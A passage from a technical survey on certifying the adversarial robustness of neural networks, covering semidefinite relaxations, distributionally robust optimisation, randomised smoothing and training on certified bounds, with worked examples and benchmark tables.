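| d·x2 | 0.707 | −0.707 | 0 |
| s² | −0.354 | 0.354 | 0 |
| d² | −0.354 | 0.354 | 0 |

On every allowed input, the third term of the certificate is zero, and the first two terms and the squares are nonnegative. So s is at most 1 + √2, and the margin 2.5 − s is at least 1.5 − √2 ≈ 0.086.

### An attack that is correct only on average

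No other choice of multipliers and squares at this degree can improve the bound, because a relaxed attack reaches it. The adversary sets x1 to 1 and tosses a fair coin to decide whether x2 is 1 or −1. It then chooses the outputs of the two units as follows:

| | x2 = 1 | x2 = −1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 chosen by the adversary | 1.707 | 0.707 | 1.207 |
| h1 in the real network | 2 | 0 | 1 |
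| h1(h1 − z1) | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| h2 chosen by the adversary | 0.707 | 1.707 | 1.207 |
| h2 in the real network | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| h2(h2 − z2) | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

Both ReLU equations fail in each case, but the errors cancel on average, and the relaxation constrains only averages. The inequalities h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z also hold on average, since 1.207 is more than 1. The sum h1 + h2 is 2.414 in both cases, so the margin is 0.086.

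The adversary's moments here come from an actual probability distribution over x1, x2, h1 and h2. Such a distribution always exists at degree 2, because a Gaussian can match any valid first and second moments. The attack is relaxed because the individual outcomes violate the network's equations. At higher degrees, there may be no probability distribution with the adversary's moments.

Adding the triangle inequalities wouldn't exclude this attack, because they allow h1 to average up to 1.5 when z1 averages 1. Multiplying two of the existing inequalities does exclude it. In the real network, h1 − z1 and h2 − z2 are both zero or more, so their product is too, but in the relaxed attack the product is about −0.207 in both cases. Several verifiers tighten their semidefinite relaxations by adding inequalities of this general kind, which gives them more constraints to handle.

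The difference between a square and a disc matters more in higher dimensions. Raghunathan and colleagues considered a layer of m ReLUs with random weights of 1 or −1 and n inputs between −1 and 1. The adversary tries to maximise the sum of the outputs. The linear program's bound is always at least mn/2. With very high probability, the semidefinite bound is at most a constant times m√n + n√m. When m and n are equal, the semidefinite bound is therefore smaller by a factor that grows as √n.

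### Results on trained networks

Raghunathan and colleagues tested three classifiers of handwritten digits on 1,000 images each, with ε = 0.1. None had been trained on the new semidefinite bound. The PGD row gives the share of images that the attack caused the network to misclassify, and the other rows give the share each method could not certify.

| | Trained on a gradient bound | Trained on Wong and Kolter's linear bound | Trained on PGD attacks |
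|---|---|---|---|
| PGD attack | 15% | 18% | 9% |
| Semidefinite program | 20% | 20% | 18% |
| Linear program | 97% | 22% | 100% |

The linear program worked well only on the network trained for it. For a typical input, about 20% of that network's hidden units could switch between active and inactive, compared with 75% in the network trained on a gradient bound. The semidefinite program did well on all three networks, and slightly beat the linear program even on the network trained for linear bounds.

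The figure of 100% somewhat overstates the weakness of linear programs. Both methods bounded the intermediate units of the four-layer network trained on PGD attacks with IBP, which is loose. Salman and colleagues' best linear program computes these bounds much more carefully, and it left about 62% of images uncertified on a smaller network trained on attacks, at the same ε. The semidefinite program also depends on intermediate bounds, and without them it left more than 90% uncertified.

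Some of the images that the semidefinite program could not certify may be vulnerable to a stronger attack than PGD. Their margin after the PGD attack averaged 1.2, compared with 4.5 for the certified images.

### Why the cost grows so quickly

The semidefinite program took about 25 minutes per image on a four-core processor, and the linear program took about 5. The gap widens on larger networks because the semidefinite program's matrix has a row and a column for every variable, and standard methods take time roughly proportional to the cube of the matrix's size. Doubling the network therefore multiplies the time by about eight. Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SDP-CROWN*, consider full semidefinite verification prohibitive above about 10,000 neurons, even with specialised solvers and fast hardware.

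The multipliers take up little space. A checker can subtract the multiplied constraints from the objective and test whether the remaining matrix is positive semidefinite. For the network with 10,000 ReLUs, this test takes a little under a trillion arithmetic operations, which is manageable on an ordinary computer. Finding good multipliers takes most of the computation, because a solver has to repeat calculations of this size many times.

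As with linear relaxations, a verifier can stop early. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, used a simpler relaxation for networks with one hidden layer. It reduces the problem to maximising yᵀMy, where y has D entries between −1 and 1 and M depends only on the network's weights. For any list of numbers c1, …, cD,

yᵀMy ≤ D·λ + (the sum of the positive ci),

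where λ is the largest eigenvalue of M after subtracting the ci from its diagonal, or zero if that eigenvalue is negative. Any choice of c gives a valid bound, and checking it requires one eigenvalue. But the bound is loose. On the network trained to make it small, it left 35% of test images uncertified, whereas the later semidefinite program left 20%.

SDP-CROWN uses semidefinite programming only to improve the linear bounds that CROWN-style methods pass backwards through a network. Suppose two ReLUs receive inputs from a disc of radius 1. Bounding each unit over the surrounding square gives

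ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2) ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1.

The semidefinite calculation lowers the constant from 1 to 1/√2 ≈ 0.707, which is the best possible for this slope. With n units, the improvement can reach a factor of √n, and the method adds only one parameter per layer.

The next table gives certified accuracy on 200 images and average time per image for two of the networks Chiu and colleagues tested. The adversary was limited to an ℓ2 ball.

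| Method | Small digit classifier | Large photograph classifier |
|---|---|---|
| α-CROWN | 1.5% (1.2 s) | 2.5% (47 s) |
| β-CROWN, which also splits cases | 36% (302 s) | 5% (289 s) |
| Best linear program | 9% (75 s) | too slow |
| Full semidefinite program | 53% (about 18 min) | too slow |
| SDP-CROWN | 32.5% (2.5 s) | 63.5% (73 s) |
| Upper limit from PGD | 54% | 72.5% |

On the small network, the full semidefinite program came within one percentage point of the limit set by PGD. It was too slow for the other eight networks in the study, including the large photograph classifier, which has about 65,000 neurons.

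These conditions favour SDP-CROWN. Bounding each unit over a box loses the most precision on an ℓ2 ball, and Chiu and colleagues had trained the networks to limit how much a small input change can affect the output. A crude certificate that multiplies together the most each layer can stretch its input certified 47.5% on the large network in 1.2 seconds, far more than β-CROWN did. The 2026 method for ℓ2 balls in the section on linear relaxations extends the same approach.

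Another way to save time is to reserve the semidefinite program for the hard images. Maleki and Adibi (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, tried a linear program first and used the semidefinite one only on images that the linear program could not certify. On one digit classifier, this took 72 minutes instead of the 156 needed by the semidefinite program alone, and it raised the certified share from 22% to 36%. In theory, a tighter method should certify everything that a looser one can. Maleki and Adibi attribute the increase to the semidefinite solver failing to converge on some images. The linear program alone certified 14%, and since 14% and 22% add up to 36%, the two methods can have certified hardly any of the same images. Failure to converge may not fully explain this, because a semidefinite relaxation without the triangle inequalities is not always tighter than a linear one.

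### Where degree 2 is the best efficient method

Researchers know exactly how good the degree-2 relaxation is for constraint satisfaction problems. In these problems, each variable takes one of a fixed number of values, and each constraint involves a few variables and has one of a fixed list of forms. The aim is to satisfy as many constraints as possible. In Max-Cut, for example, the aim is to divide the vertices of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between them.

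If we label the groups 1 and −1, an edge whose endpoints have labels a and b is cut when ab = −1, so it contributes (1 − ab)/2. On a triangle, the best division cuts two of the three edges, a share of 2/3. The pseudodistribution in which each product ab averages −0.5 makes each edge contribute 3/4, so the relaxed share is 3/4. Goemans and Williamson showed in 1995 that the true value is never less than about 0.878 times the relaxed one.

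The basic semidefinite program extends this relaxation to all constraint satisfaction problems. For each constraint, the adversary supplies a probability distribution over the values of its variables. A single positive semidefinite matrix must match all these distributions on every variable and on every pair of variables that share a constraint.

In 2008, Prasad Raghavendra proved that any example whose value this program overestimates leads to a hardness result. Suppose the program gives an example the value r, but its true value is t. *Robust Approximation and the Arity Barrier at Width Two* (2026) states that, if the Unique Games Conjecture holds, it is NP-hard to distinguish problems of the same type with true value at least r − ξ from those with true value at most t + ξ, for any small ξ > 0. For the triangle, r = 3/4 and t = 2/3, so under the conjecture it is NP-hard to distinguish graphs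 in which some division cuts nearly 3/4 of the edges from graphs in which no division cuts much more than 2/3.

As with ReLU networks, this also limits certificates. Unless NP equals coNP, no proof system has, for every graph of the second kind, a short proof that the graph is not of the first kind.

### The Unique Games Conjecture is now a theorem

A unique game is a graph whose vertices need labels from a fixed list. Each edge has a rule that pairs off the labels, so the label at one end determines the label required at the other. If some labelling satisfies every rule, it is easy to find by trying each label for one vertex and following the rules from there. Subhash Khot conjectured in 2002 that the problem becomes hard if even a few rules must fail. Under his conjecture, for any ε and δ above zero, with enough labels, it is NP-hard to tell a game in which some labelling satisfies at least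 1 − ε of the edges from one in which none satisfies more than δ of them.

An AI model at OpenAI proved this, and the company released the proof, which translates 3-SAT formulas into unique games in deterministic polynomial time, in October 2026. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) reports that a machine-checked version in Lean covers the full statement, and that the conjecture came up as a subgoal while the model was working on a question about the basic semidefinite program. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) also lists a proof, without using the conjecture, that beating Goemans and Williamson's ratio for Max-Cut is NP-hard. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, told him there are direct proofs of this kind for all constraint satisfaction problems.

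Raghavendra's theorem now depends only on the assumption that P ≠ NP. Under that assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can estimate the largest satisfiable share of constraints with a better worst-case guarantee than the basic semidefinite program, apart from arbitrarily small errors. Solving the sum-of-squares relaxation takes polynomial time at any fixed degree, so using degree 4 or degree 10 cannot improve this guarantee either. In 2014, when the conjecture was open, Barak and Steurer called higher-degree sums of squares the most promising way to refute it.

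Researchers can now prove hardness by finding examples on which the program does badly. *No polynomial-time 7/8-approximation algorithm for MAX SAT, assuming UGC and P≠NP* (Brakensiek, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this for the problem of satisfying as many clauses as possible when each has at most five variables. Under the assumptions in its title, the paper shows that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee even 0.8742 of the optimum, which rules out the natural target of 7/8.

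### What this implies for neural networks

Verifying a neural network is not a constraint satisfaction problem in this sense. The inputs are continuous, the weights can be any numbers, and one unit may depend on thousands of others. A verifier also must determine whether a single margin is positive, rather than what fraction of a set of constraints can hold at once.

The hardness half of the result still applies to some networks. For any graph, we can build a network that takes one input between −1 and 1 per vertex and outputs the sum of |xi − xj|/2 over all edges, using two ReLUs for each absolute value. This function is convex, so it reaches its maximum at a corner of the box, where every input is 1 or −1 and the output is the number of edges cut. A verifier that bounds the network's largest output therefore also bounds Max-Cut. If P and NP differ, no polynomial-time verifier can guarantee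 an approximation factor better than about 0.878 on all such networks.

The optimality half does not carry over to ReLU networks, since no theorem shows that Raghunathan and colleagues' relaxation, or any other semidefinite program, is the best efficient method for them. Even for constraint satisfaction problems, the guarantee concerns only the worst case, and another method can do better on a particular example. For example, a degree-4 proof is exact on the triangle. On the small network, relaxing the two units jointly with linear inequalities proves the exact margin of 0.5, while the degree-2 certificate proves a margin of 0.086.

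## Adversaries that choose a distribution or a classifier

Some relaxations need little more than a single multiplier, regardless of the network's size. Distributionally robust optimisation lets the adversary move a whole data set instead of one input. Randomised smoothing lets the adversary replace the network with any other classifier that is correct equally often under random noise. The resulting certificates are short because they use very little information about the network, but this also limits what they can prove.

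### Moving a whole data set

Distributionally robust optimisation measures a model by its worst average performance over data distributions P that differ somewhat from the known distribution Q. In the Wasserstein version, moving an example from z0 to z has a cost c(z, z0), such as the squared distance between them. The Wasserstein distance from Q to P is the lowest average cost of turning Q into P, and the adversary may choose any P within distance ρ of Q, where ρ is its transport budget.

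The adversary tries to raise the average of a loss ℓ(z), which is high where the margin is low. An attack therefore gives a lower bound on the worst average loss and a certificate gives an upper bound, the reverse of their roles for the margin.

Another common way to limit the adversary is an f-divergence, which compares the probabilities that P and Q give to each outcome. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) attributes the popularity of both f-divergences and Wasserstein distances in machine learning to their smooth objectives and clean duals. With an f-divergence such as the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the adversary can only reweight examples that Q already contains. A Wasserstein adversary can create new ones, so it is the better model of someone who alters images.

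This adversary has more freedom than one with a separate budget for each example, because its budget limits only the average cost. Suppose the loss is z², half the data lie at 1 and half at 3, and the cost is the squared distance moved. If the cost for each example is limited to 0.25, the adversary does the most damage by moving the points to 1.5 and 3.5, for an average loss of 7.25. If only the average cost is limited to 0.25, it can move them to about 1.22 and 3.67, which raises the average loss to 7.49.

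### A price on distance

The dual of this problem is

worst average loss = the minimum over γ ≥ 0 of ( γρ + the average of φγ(z0) ),

where φγ(z0) = the maximum over z of ( ℓ(z) − γ·c(z, z0) ).

In φγ, the adversary may move the example z0 any distance, but the multiplier γ times the transport cost is subtracted from the loss. The total penalty for an adversary within the budget is at most γρ, so adding γρ back gives an upper bound on the loss for every γ. Because φγ is averaged over the examples, the problem splits into a separate search for each one.

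Now put all the data at z = 1, with the same loss and cost and a budget of 0.25. Moving everything to 1.5 uses the whole budget and gives a loss of 2.25. For any γ above 1, the penalised loss z² − γ(z − 1)² has its maximum at z = γ/(γ − 1), where it equals γ/(γ − 1). The bounds for several prices are:

| γ | γρ | Penalised worst loss | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.375 | 3 | 3.375 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
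| 3 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 2.5 |

At γ = 3, the bound equals the attack's loss, so both are optimal. Any other γ gives a looser bound, because a smaller γ lets the adversary move too far and a larger one makes γρ too large. The best γ is also the rate at which the worst loss grows with the budget ρ. In this example, the worst loss is (1 + √ρ)², which has a slope of 3 at ρ = 0.25.

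### Adversarial training with its own certificate

For a neural network, φγ is hard to compute. If the search stops at a local maximum, the value it returns is too low and the resulting certificate is invalid. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and colleagues, 2017) solves this by making the penalised loss concave, so that gradient ascent can find its only maximum.

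They assume that the loss is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved, so the loss curves upwards by at most L in any direction. If the cost curves upwards by at least 1 in every direction, the penalised loss, which is the loss minus γ times the cost, curves downwards by at least γ − L. It is therefore concave for any γ above L. In the worked case, the loss and the cost both have a second derivative of 2, so the penalised loss has a second derivative of 2 − 2γ and γ only has to exceed 1.

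A ReLU's slope jumps at zero, so no finite L satisfies the smoothness assumption. Sinha and colleagues recommend smooth units instead, such as the exponential linear unit, which outputs z when z is positive and e^z − 1 when it is negative.

Concavity also limits the error from stopping early, so the search for an attack also produces the certificate. If a function curves downwards by at least k everywhere and its gradient at the current point has length s, its maximum is at most s²/(2k) above the current value. In the worked case with γ = 3, k is 4. At the starting point z = 1, the value is 1 and the slope is 2, so the bound is 1 + 4/8 = 1.5, which equals the true maximum.

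The training procedure fixes γ and repeats three steps:

1. Draw a training example.
2. Starting from it, take some gradient steps (15 in the experiments) that raise the loss minus γ times the cost.
3. Adjust the network's weights to lower the loss at the point reached.

This is adversarial training with a penalty on distance instead of the hard limit that Mądry and colleagues use. The adversary can change images but not labels, because the penalty for changing a label is infinite. Training takes 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, about the same as other kinds of adversarial training.

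After training, one can move every example to its worst point and record the average cost, ρ̂. The average loss at these points is exactly the worst average loss on the training data for a budget of ρ̂. In the worked case, fixing γ = 3 moves the data to 1.5, so ρ̂ = 0.25 and the loss is 2.25. The same γ gives a valid but looser bound for other budgets. For a budget of 1, it gives 4.5, while the true worst loss is 4.

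Sinha and colleagues add a statistical error term so that their bound also covers new data. The term shrinks as the data set grows, but they concede that it may be too large for security-critical uses, and they leave it out of their plots. The bound does not need this term if it only has to cover perturbations of a fixed test set. Even then, it limits only the average loss and guarantees nothing about any particular image.

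### Why the guarantee covers only moderate perturbations

A larger budget requires a smaller penalty γ, but the penalised loss loses concavity if γ falls below L. In the main experiment on handwritten digits, the penalised loss was strongly concave for 98% of the training examples. When Sinha and colleagues halved γ to train against a stronger adversary, the loss stopped being strongly concave for more than 10% of them.

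These networks had no full guarantee even at the higher γ. Combining a bound for each layer gives a provable upper bound on L, but for a digit classifier that bound was about two million. The table shows the share of test images misclassified when PGD can change each pixel by up to the stated fraction of the brightness range.

| Training | No attack | 0.05 | 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.5% | 96.5% | 100% |
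| γ = 1, too low for the guarantee | 1.5% | 11.2% | 48.4% |
| γ = 10 million, high enough for it | 1.5% | 96.6% | 100% |

When the penalty γ for moving examples is large enough to guarantee concavity, the adversary hardly moves them, so training against it has no visible effect. Penalising large weights reduced the proven bound on γ to about 800, but the network then misclassified about 12% of unaltered digits, and training at γ = 1,000 still gave no more robustness than ordinary training. Sinha and colleagues found no setting that gave the guarantee, good accuracy and a clear gain in robustness together. For large perturbations, they describe their method as "another heuristic".

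For ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, the proven bound was too large to be useful. Freezing most of the network and letting the adversary alter the features it computes reduced the bound to 822.5, well below the chosen γ of 100,000. However, the guarantee then covers changes to those features, not to the pixels.

### Replacing the classifier

Averaging the loss over random noise added to the input makes it smooth without changing the network. If the loss always lies between 0 and 1, averaging over Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ gives a function whose smoothness constant L is at most about 0.48/σ² for any network. *Certified Distributional Robustness on Smoothed Classifiers* (2020) combines such noise with a Wasserstein adversary. Researchers more often use the noise to certify one input at a time.

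This method, randomised smoothing, turns a network f into a smoothed classifier g, which adds Gaussian noise to the input and returns the class that f is most likely to give. The certificate applies to g, not to f. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the first tight guarantee for randomised smoothing in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019).

Suppose there are two classes, and f gives the correct one with probability p on noisy copies of x. The certificate uses no other fact about f, so the adversary can choose a perturbation δ and also replace f with any classifier that is correct with probability p on those copies. This is a relaxation because f is one of the classifiers the adversary can choose.

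For a given δ, the adversary chooses which noisy images its classifier gets right. Together, these images must have probability p when the noise is centred on x, but as little probability as possible when it is centred on x + δ. The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests, shows that a greedy choice is best. The adversary ranks images by the ratio of their likelihood after the shift to their likelihood before it, then accepts them from the lowest ratio up until their total probability before the shift is p. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) treats this as a knapsack problem and extends it to inputs of mixed types.

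For Gaussian noise, the ratio is

exp( δ·(z − x)/σ² − |δ|²/(2σ²) ),

which rises as z moves in the direction of δ. The worst classifier therefore has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Let Φ(t) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. Measured from x in units of σ, the boundary lies at a distance of Φ⁻¹(p). The perturbation moves the centre of the noise |δ|/σ closer to it, so the probability of the correct class falls to

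Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − |δ|/σ ).

This bound stays above one half as long as |δ| is less than σΦ⁻¹(p), which is the certified radius. If σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, then Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.326 and the radius is about 1.16. A perturbation of length 1 could lower the probability from 99% to 62.8% at worst. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, such a perturbation could change one pixel value across its full range or 1,000 values by about 8/255 each.

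A proof that uses only p cannot certify a larger radius, because for any perturbation longer than the radius, the flat-boundary classifier has the same p and fails. If f has a flat boundary, the radius equals the distance to that boundary.

### One multiplier for the noise

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Black-Box Certification with Randomized Smoothing*, derive the same bound from a Lagrangian. Apart from the limit on δ, the adversary has one constraint, that its classifier must be correct with probability p around x. If this constraint has a multiplier λ, the adversary can decide about each noisy image separately. Let π0 and πδ be the probability densities of the noisy image before and after the shift. The adversary's best choice is to classify z correctly exactly where πδ(z) is below λπ0(z), which gives the bound

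λp − the integral over all z of max( λπ0(z) − πδ(z), 0 ).

By weak duality, every λ ≥ 0 gives a valid lower bound on the probability of the correct class. For σ = 0.5, p = 0.99 and a perturbation of length 1, the bounds are:

| λ | Certified probability of the correct class |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.307 |
| 10 | 0.617 |
| 14.2 | 0.628 |
| 20 | 0.616 |

Any of the last three values proves that g still gives the right answer. The best λ is the likelihood ratio at the flat boundary, and it gives the same bound as the Neyman-Pearson lemma.

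The Lagrangian also works for other noise distributions. With Laplace noise of scale b and a limit on the sum of the absolute changes to the pixels, Zhang and colleagues recover the certified radius from earlier work, −b·ln(2(1 − p)), which is about 3.9b at p = 0.99. They argue that Gaussian noise is a poor choice in high dimensions because nearly all of it lies in a thin shell far from the original image. For a 32×32 colour image and σ = 0.5, the noise typically has length about 28, or 24 times the certified radius in the example. They propose noise that is more concentrated near the centre and report that it gives better certificates.

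*A Framework for Robustness Certification of Smoothed Classifiers Using F-Divergences* (2020), also by Dvijotham and colleagues, enlarges the action space by letting the adversary choose any distribution within a given f-divergence of the original one, instead of only shifting the noise. *CRFL* (2021), which applies the method to noise in a model's weights, notes that convex optimisation solves this problem efficiently. The dual has one multiplier for the limit on the divergence and another for the requirement that the probabilities add up to 1.

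For the KL divergence, we can calculate how much this freedom reduces the certified radius. Shifting Gaussian noise by δ produces a divergence of |δ|²/(2σ²). An adversary that can choose any distribution needs a divergence of −½·ln(4p(1 − p)) to bring the probability of the correct class down to one half. The certified radius is therefore σ√(−ln(4p(1 − p))), or about 0.90 in the example instead of 1.16. But the method works for any noise whose divergence we can bound. According to *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues, 2022), Dvijotham and colleagues also used the probabilities of all the classes, not only that of the most likely one, and obtained slightly better certificates than earlier methods.

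Researchers are still finding new uses for these duals. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) applies one to a classifier with noise in both its weights and inputs. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) extends smoothing to cover an adversary that can tamper with both training and testing.

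### Estimating p from samples

Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They run f on 100 noisy copies of the image to guess the most likely class, then on another 100,000 to count how often that class appears. They then replace p with a lower confidence bound that has at most a 0.1% chance of exceeding p.

If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies get the correct class, the confidence bound is about 0.989, which reduces the radius in the example from 1.16 to about 1.14. With 990 correct out of 1,000, the radius would be only about 0.99. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the confidence bound is 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993, which limits the radius to about 3.8σ. A radius of 5σ would take about 24 million copies.

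The result is a statistical certificate with up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, so a set of 10,000 could contain about ten false ones. This chance of error comes from the sampling, and the adversary may still choose the worst perturbation. (A later section covers the separate problem of estimating how often a network fails on random inputs.) Checking such a certificate requires trusting the original samples or drawing new ones, whereas a list of multipliers can be checked by arithmetic alone.

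The method scales well because it only requires running the network. Cohen and colleagues used it with a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, where no other certified defence had worked. Their results show the price of more noise:

| Radius | Best σ | Certified accuracy | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 37% | 57% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 19% | 57% |
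| 3 | 1 | 12% | 44% |

The network had to be trained on noisy images, since a network trained without heavy noise tends to misclassify images that contain it, which makes p small. Certifying one image took 110 seconds. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) proposes "proxy certificates" that take less computation and give marginal guarantees, which hold on average over inputs instead of for each one.

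### Using more information about the network

The radius σΦ⁻¹(p) does not depend on the number of pixels, which is a weakness when the adversary may change every pixel slightly. For a 32×32 colour image, a radius of 1.16 covers changes of up to 5.4 brightness steps in every pixel value. For a 224×224 image, it covers only about 0.8 of a step, less than the two steps that made the classifier label a sloth as a race car in the first section.

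Part of the problem is that p contains no information about where the errors are. Ettedgui and colleagues consider a classifier that errs only inside a very narrow cone with its tip at x. With noise spread evenly over a ball, the smoothed classifier is almost never wrong near x. But the certificate must hold for the worst classifier with the same p, and the probability it can guarantee falls towards zero as the dimension grows. On three classifiers of small photographs, a test for this looseness was positive for nearly half of the correctly classified images.

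Measuring how often f is correct under a second kind of noise adds a constraint on the adversary and a multiplier to the certificate. The extra noise only gathers information, so it doesn't affect the accuracy of g. Ettedgui and colleagues proved that with enough kinds of noise, the bound gets arbitrarily close to the true worst case for g. Without prior knowledge of the network, however, their proof needs a number of kinds of noise that grows exponentially with the dimension, so the tight certificate is again exponentially long.

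*Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) shows that in a two-class problem, one well-chosen extra noise distribution is in principle enough to find the exact radius. This distribution has to cover exactly the region where the network predicts one of the classes, and finding that region is as hard as the original problem. The practical version uses noise cut off at a certain distance from x. If the network makes no errors within that distance and the main noise is concentrated near the centre, the certified radius is at least 0.02σ√d when the number of dimensions d is large enough. For a 224×224 colour image, this is about 7.8σ. Real networks satisfy the no-error assumption only for some images, but Li and colleagues found larger radii than earlier methods on all three data sets they tested. They also report that using the gradient of the smoothed classifier,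 as earlier work had done, brings only marginal gains and takes many samples.

*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) instead lets the amount of noise vary with the image, so that fragile images get less. The Neyman-Pearson argument allows little such variation, so the paper relies on the fact that, for fixed σ, Φ⁻¹ of the smoothed probability changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. One smoothed model predicts σ and certifies a radius within which its prediction stays the same. A second model classifies the image with that σ and certifies its own radius. The final guarantee is the smaller of the two radii.

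## Training on attacks and training on certified bounds

Salman and colleagues showed experimentally that a verifier can prove far more about a network trained on a certified bound than about one trained on attacks. An engineer who wants certificates can therefore build a stronger verifier or train a network that is easier to verify.

### The min-max objective

Write θ for all the weights of the network and L(θ, x) for its loss on input x. Ordinary training adjusts θ to lower the average loss on the training examples. Robust training lowers the average worst-case loss instead:

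minimise over θ the average, over all training examples, of ( the maximum of L(θ, x) over all x in S ),

where S is the allowed set around each example. Mądry and colleagues posed the problem in this form in 2017.

The loss has to fall as the margin m rises. With two classes, the usual choice is the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−m)), which is 0.693 at a margin of zero and approaches 0 as the margin grows. With more classes, each wrong class i has its own margin m_i, and the usual loss is log(1 + Σ_i e^(−m_i)).

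The highest loss therefore occurs where the margin is lowest, so the inner maximum is the verification problem from the first section. Training would have to solve it for every example at every step, which takes far too long. An attack overestimates the worst-case margin and so underestimates the loss, while a certificate does the opposite:

loss at an attack ≤ worst-case loss ≤ loss at a certified bound.

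Adversarial training minimises the left-hand side and certified training minimises the right-hand side. On the small network from the first section, PGD (projected gradient descent) finds the true worst margin of 0.5, which gives a loss of 0.474. IBP (interval bound propagation) certifies only that the margin is at least −1.5, which gives a loss of 1.701.

### Danskin's theorem

Gradient descent on the worst-case loss requires its gradient with respect to θ. The worst input can move when the weights change, but John Danskin proved in the 1960s that we can often ignore this movement when computing the gradient. Suppose S is closed and bounded, and L and its gradient in θ are continuous in θ and x. If exactly one input x* attains the maximum, the gradient of the worst-case loss is the gradient of L(θ, x*) with x* held fixed. This justifies adversarial training, which finds the worst input,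 treats it as an ordinary training example and takes a gradient step.

If several inputs tie for the highest loss, a training step on only one of them may not reduce the worst-case loss. Suppose the small network has output weights v1 and v2, both initially 1, so that its margin is 2.5 − v1·h1 − v2·h2. The corner (1, 1) produces h = (2, 0) and the corner (1, −1) produces h = (0, 2), so both have a margin of 0.5. A training step on the first corner lowers only v1. If v1 falls to 0.9, the margin at that corner rises to 0.7, but the margin at the other stays at 0.5, so the worst case does not improve. In other problems, such a step can raise the worst-case loss by increasing the loss at another tied input.

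The theorem also assumes that the search has found the maximum, which PGD cannot guarantee. On the small network, PGD gets stuck if it starts at (−0.8, 0.1), where the margin is 2.5 and the loss only 0.079. Both units output zero there, so the gradient with respect to v1 and v2 is also zero. Training therefore does not change these weights, even though lowering them would improve the true worst case. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that the theorem does not strictly apply to their method, because the search is approximate and ReLUs are not differentiable at zero. They relied on experiments showing that the gradients were useful anyway.

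When the search for attacks is inexact, the training loss can also fall over many steps either because the network has become more robust or because the attack has become worse at finding failures, and the loss alone is not enough to tell which. *Training Verified Learners with Learned Verifiers* (Dvijotham, Gowal and colleagues, 2018) points out that many early defences hid the gradients that attacks rely on, so stronger attacks easily broke them. It credits Mądry and colleagues' method with avoiding this, but notes that the method still cannot rule out a stronger adversary.

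### Why a certified bound can be trained on

For any weights θ and any feasible multipliers, duality gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss without an exact search. If we hold the multipliers fixed and differentiate with respect to θ, we get the exact gradient of a valid bound, even if poor multipliers make that bound loose. In a two-class problem with cross-entropy loss, an example's margin is provably positive once training brings its bound below log 2 ≈ 0.693. An attack loss below 0.693 doesn't prove this, because a stronger attack might find a higher loss.

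Backpropagation can compute the gradient because the bound itself comes from a network-like calculation. IBP, for example, uses only additions, multiplications and ReLUs.

Training on a bound also changes the network to suit the relaxation. Suppose the first layer of the small network computes z1 = x1 + w·x2 and z2 = x1 − w·x2, where w was 1 in the original. For every w between 0 and 1, the true worst margin is 0.5, but IBP lets each unit reach 1 + w, so its bound is 0.5 − 2w.

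At the attack (1, 0.1), both units are active and the w terms cancel, so changing w would not reduce the adversarial loss. Training on the interval bound lowers w until it reaches 0, where the bound is exact. But the network's output then no longer depends on x2, which makes the network less accurate if x2 carries information about the correct label.

### A second network that chooses the multipliers

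Certified training takes longer if every step must solve an optimisation problem for the multipliers. Dvijotham, Gowal and colleagues avoided this by training two networks together, a predictor that classifies images and a verifier that estimates the multipliers. The verifier takes the predictor's activations and the correct label, and outputs a multiplier for each equation that links one layer of the predictor to the next. The training loss is a weighted sum of the ordinary loss and a term that grows with the certified bound on how badly the predictor could violate the specification. Each step adjusts the verifier to tighten the bound and the predictor to lower it.

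The verifier network's multipliers are only approximate, but they still give a valid bound because multipliers on equations can be any real numbers. Bad training only makes the bound looser. By contrast, the multipliers in Wong and Kolter's dual must satisfy exact conditions, so slightly wrong ones could fail to give a valid bound.

On digits with ε = 0.1, the method took 6 minutes to match a result that had taken Wong and Kolter 5 hours on a slightly slower graphics processor. Dvijotham and colleagues believed it also produced the first nontrivial certified result on CIFAR-10, a data set of small colour photographs. The table gives error rates for small convolutional networks at ε = 0.03, and its last column counts every image without a certificate as an error.

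| Training | No attack | PGD attack | Certified bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26.27% | 99.99% | 100% |
| On PGD attacks | 39.00% | 68.08% | 100% |
| With a learned verifier | 51.36% | 67.28% | 73.33% |

A verifier that outputs zero for every multiplier is equivalent to IBP. When Dvijotham and colleagues trained only on the certified term, this trivial verifier gave a bound of 72.21% on the photographs, while the best learned one gave 70.79%. The gap was larger on street-number images, at 45.92% against 41.52%. Most of the benefit on photographs therefore came from training on some valid bound rather than from good multipliers.

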